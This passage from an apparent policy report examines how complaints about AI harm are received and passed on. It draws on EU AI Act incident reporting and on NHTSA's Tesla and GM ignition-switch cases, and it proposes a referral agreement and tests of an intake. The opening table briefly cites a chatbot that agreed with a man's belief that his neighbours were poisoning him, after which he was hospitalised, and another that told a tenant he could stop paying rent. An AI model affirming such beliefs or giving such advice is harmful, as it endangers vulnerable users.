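| A chatbot agrees with a man that his neighbours are poisoning him, and he ends up in hospital | Probably not, because a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system |
| Software stops a woman's benefits by mistake | Possibly, if the software counts as AI and the mistake breached her fundamental rights |
| A boy makes a nude picture of a classmate with an app | No. The Act bans such apps, but Article 73 covers high-risk systems |
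| A chatbot tells a tenant that he can stop paying rent | Probably not, for the same reason as the man in hospital |
| A caller with a cloned voice takes a father's savings | No |

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The case of the man in hospital might reach a regulator that way if the developer hears about it and accepts that its model played a part.

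A complaint can also start the reporting deadlines in Article 73, which run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If the benefits office files the woman's complaint as a late payment, its staff may not realise there is anything to report. An intake office can send a dated notice to both the benefits office and the software's maker, so that neither could easily say it didn't know.

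The wording of a reporting duty affects how well it works. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

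### From a driver's complaint to an investigation

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has long used complaints from vehicle owners to find defects. Its recent cases about Tesla's driver-assistance software concern harm caused by the software's own decisions.

Most owners complain through an online form. Screeners pick out complaints that might point to a safety defect, and analysts look for similar ones and propose an investigation. If senior staff agree, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It can then move to an engineering analysis, the final stage. In most cases, it decides whether there should be a recall within a year of starting that analysis (Fortune, 2022, on an earlier Tesla case).

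In October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Owners had complained that their cars drove through red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, sometimes without warning. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) counts 44 of these complaints, along with 14 incidents from the media and from the crash reports that companies must file. The evaluation covers about 2.9 million cars, so NHTSA acted on roughly one complaint for every 65,000 cars.

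Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash. The other 41 came from drivers who had seen the car do something dangerous without crashing, and a system that collected only crash reports would have missed those complaints.

Before opening the case, NHTSA's staff also talked to the police and transport authority in Maryland. Several of the incidents had happened at one junction in Joppa, which suggested the fault was repeatable. A single driver whose car ran that light could easily have put it down to bad luck. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there.

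By 3 December NHTSA had 62 complaints and sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for:

- every complaint, field report, damage claim and lawsuit that may relate to the problem, and how Tesla searched for them
- the software version, time and place of each incident
- the miles driven with FSD switched on and off, month by month
- a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation
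- every relevant change to the software, and whether Tesla plans a recall for it.

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the mileage question to 23 February. An AI regulator with similar powers could send nearly the same letter to a chatbot company, asking for the number of conversations instead of miles, but it would do better to collect that number routinely. Senator Markey's office (2026) argued in a letter that the safety data NHTSA gathers on automated driving has dangerous gaps.

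The demand for Tesla's own complaint files is important because most people complain to a company first. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. When NHTSA opened its investigation of sudden braking in Teslas, it had 354 complaints (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). When it closed that evaluation in June 2026, it had 1,182 complaints from owners and 25,731 reports from Tesla (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). Tesla's files held about 22 reports for each complaint to the regulator.

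Complaints also miss some problems. NHTSA's investigation of crashes involving Tesla's FSD in glare and other poor visibility began with four crash reports from Tesla. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and no complaints from owners. Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the agency upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall.

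The same case also shows the limits of company reports. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the part of the software that detects poor visibility. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led the company to report too few crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a separate inquiry into late reports, which Tesla blamed on a data collection problem it said it had fixed.

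Some cases end without a recall. NHTSA investigated low-speed bumps involving Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a car park. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 17 complaints. Tesla issued six software updates, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, but may reopen it, according to Electrek. The owners got a safer feature, though nobody can prove that their complaints caused the updates.

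People can also petition NHTSA to open an investigation. In October 2026 it was reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's driverless taxis of speeding in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Federal law requires the agency to grant or deny a petition within 120 days, but does not require it to answer an ordinary complaint.

### The complaints that NHTSA set aside

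NHTSA's complaint system once failed badly. Between 2003 and 2014 it received complaints about General Motors cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, stopping the engine and disabling the airbags. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, explains how NHTSA missed the defect. One employee did the initial screening of every complaint, about 330 a day, and spent half the day on other work, which left about 45 seconds for each complaint. The screener passed about 10% to eight colleagues for a closer look, with no guarantee that anyone would read the other 90% again.

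Many complaints were also in the wrong category, and the screener estimated that owners picked the wrong car part in 50% to 75% of complaints. Staff miscategorized complaints too. In 2003 a driver reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. Contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches.

NHTSA's best chance to catch the ignition switch problem came in 2007, when GM sent it a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The trooper had searched NHTSA's own website, found five complaints about the same switch, and suggested that it had stopped the airbags from opening. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file and didn't note the connection. Later that year, staff considered a proposal to investigate the airbags but turned it down without recording why. The screener assigned to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and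 nobody took over.

The trooper's search is a good argument for letting outsiders read complaints. Nobody outside law enforcement could make a similar discovery in the FTC's closed database.

NHTSA accepted the findings and announced new training and standards for reviewing complaints, according to Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015). The auditors had already told it in 2011 to record its review of each complaint and link it to any investigation. They later checked whether NHTSA had followed this and other earlier advice, and counted an action as consistent only if NHTSA had taken it in 90% of the cases they examined (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016).

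At least some of that linking is now public. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists the reference numbers of all 44 complaints behind the FSD case, so owners can check whether theirs was included. But the Tesla cases can't show whether NHTSA overlooks fewer defects than it used to, because they are cases it noticed. To find that out, someone would have to audit a sample of the complaints it sets aside today.

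### A referral agreement

NHTSA can receive a complaint, investigate it and seek a recall itself. But AI harm usually involves several bodies, so those bodies need to agree in advance on how to pass reports to each other.

The amended AI Act contains a useful model for passing on findings. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of breaking the rules can ask the office to look into it. The request must name the company, describe the facts, say which rule it may have broken and explain the suspicion. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. If it does act, it must tell the authority about major developments and the outcome.

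The duty to give reasons is the best part of this procedure because it requires a response. But four months is too long when the harm is continuing. The Act gives the AI Office only 30 days when a national authority needs information about a model to finish an investigation. The draft agreement below, between a police force, a consumer agency and an AI regulator, uses that figure. Its other numbers are guesses that the three bodies should adjust after a few months.

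| Term | What the three bodies agree |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Refer the same day if someone is in danger or the event is on the list for which one report is enough. Refer within five working days if three separate cases in 90 days name the same product, or if the first body has no power to act |
| Minimum data | Product and company, what happened and when, the kind of harm, the part AI played and how sure staff are, what evidence exists and who holds it, what the reporter agreed to share, and the action requested |
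| Deadline | A named person confirms receipt within one working day. The receiver accepts or refuses, with reasons, within two working days if the case is urgent and 30 days if it isn't |
| Reply to the reporter | The first body tells the reporter about the decision within five working days, including what the new body can't do for them |
| Published summary | Every six months, the three bodies publish the number of referrals they sent, accepted, refused and left unanswered, the reasons for refusals, and any changes that followed |

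Suppose that police receive reports from three schools in two months, and each names the same app for making nude pictures. The officer at each school is there to interview a boy and has little reason to think about the app. But the agreement's list includes apps that make sexual images of children, so police notify the AI regulator the day they receive the first report. Police keep the cases against the boys. The regulator gets the app's name, the dates and the number of victims, but no pictures or pupils' names, and looks into taking the app off the market. The consumer agency finds out who collected the payments. If the regulator refuses because the app's maker is beyond its reach, the summary records the refusal so that lawmakers can see it.

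Danger to a person still comes first. A referral to a regulator doesn't replace a call to an ambulance or a crisis line.

### Objections to sharing and publishing

Privacy is the most serious objection. A woman who tells a police officer about a sexual image hasn't agreed to tell a consumer agency. For most referrals, the receiver needs only the staff fields. If it needs more, it can ask the first body, which then asks her. If she says no, staff can still count her case without passing on anything that identifies her. Published figures can also identify people. Everyone in a small town may know who "one victim, aged 14" is, so the summary should combine small groups. These steps won't reassure everyone, since Wei and Heim found that people fear exposure even in anonymous systems.

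Companies may object that publishing unproven complaints defames their products, and they have a point. Some complaints are false, and a popular chatbot will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if the popular one is safer. But manufacturers have also used confidential settlements and court orders to hide defects in dangerous products from the public. NHTSA publishes its cases but calls a problem an "alleged defect" until it has evidence. An AI office can do the same, publish the number of complaints alongside the company's reply and how much the product is used, and correct the entry when the case ends. Before a regulator opens an investigation, the office could publish totals by type of product without naming companies, unless people need a warning. It should also get legal advice, because legal protection for official publications varies between countries.

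Prosecutors worry that a regulator's letter to a company could alert a suspect, that a witness who has read a published summary may remember things differently, and that the company may destroy evidence by repairing its model. To prevent this, a named police officer could ask the other bodies to hold off for 14 days, and give a reason for each extension. The hold shouldn't apply while the product is still putting people in danger. Article 73 sensibly requires a company that is investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The company can save a copy of the old version and then fix the fault. The Maryland case suggests that police and regulators can share information usefully, although no prosecution seems to have been at stake there.

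A company's lawyers may also advise it to write down less, so it has less to hand over in a lawsuit. Legal protection for reports can help. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. That protection makes sense for an engineer's voluntary report of a near miss, but much less for a report of serious harm, which the injured person may need to win compensation.

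### Five tests of an intake

**Planted test reports** are invented reports with a known correct outcome, sent through the normal channels. Researchers tested X this way from outside, and an office can test its own intake the same way. Some reports should come in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, one report about stopped benefits might mention software and the other might not, and staff should ask about software in both cases.

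If staff handle 18 of 20 reports correctly, they score 90%, which is the auditors' pass mark for NHTSA. But with so few reports, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the office should repeat the test every few months. It should also read the failures closely, because misfiling even one report of a suicidal teenager under "other" is a mistake worth fixing, whatever the score.

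Managers need to approve the test and keep it away from emergency lines. Test reports should use invented people, and someone should be ready to withdraw a report before an officer visits anyone. A false report to the police can be an offence, so the force must agree to the test in writing.

In **blind re-coding**, a second person classifies a random sample of old reports without seeing the original categories. For example, two people might each decide whether AI was involved in the same 200 reports.

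| | Second person: AI | Second person: no AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: AI | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First person: no AI | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 reports, or 85%. That sounds good, but most reports don't involve AI, so they would often agree by luck. The first person says "AI" 15% of the time and the second 20%. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 71% of reports. A measure called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

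(0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two people need clearer definitions. They should discuss the 30 reports on which they disagreed. Two people can also agree and both be wrong, so an investigator should check some of the reports on which they agreed.

The sample should include reports that staff closed or set aside, and the second person should check that each has a written reason for that decision. When the Inspector General's auditors did this at NHTSA, they found no justification on file for about 57% of the complaints that screeners had decided not to pursue.

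**Time to first action** is measured from when a report arrives to when someone acts on it, such as by phoning the person, asking a company to preserve a chat log or making a referral. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count. The published figures for urgent reports should include the slowest ones. If staff act on nine urgent reports within an hour and leave the tenth for a month, the median is still under an hour. The figures must also include reports that are still waiting, or an office could improve its record by never opening the difficult ones.

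The **share of referrals answered** is the percentage that receive a decision to accept or refuse, with reasons. If an office sends 40 referrals and gets 30 automatic receipts and 12 decisions, its answer rate is 30%, not the 75% it would get by counting receipts. The office should work out the rate for each recipient, since one agency that doesn't reply can account for most of the unanswered referrals. A high refusal rate also needs attention, because it may mean that staff are sending reports to the wrong place or that no body has the power to deal with that kind of harm.

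The office should be able to list the reports that contributed to each software update, recall, lawsuit or new rule it takes credit for. NHTSA lists the contributing reports when it opens a case. The office should also ask the company or regulator what prompted the change, because the real reason may have been a newspaper story or a lawsuit.

The office's reports should also be traced forward to their outcomes. Once a year, someone from outside the office could pick 20 serious reports at random and find out what happened to each. Some will have led nowhere for good reasons, such as a chat log that contradicted the complaint. But if most of the files stop after a referral, the office is collecting reports that nobody uses, even if it responds to callers quickly. An outsider should do the checking because the office's staff may not want to know the results, and complaint counts can look fine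 even when a scheme is failing, as they did for Robodebt's officials.
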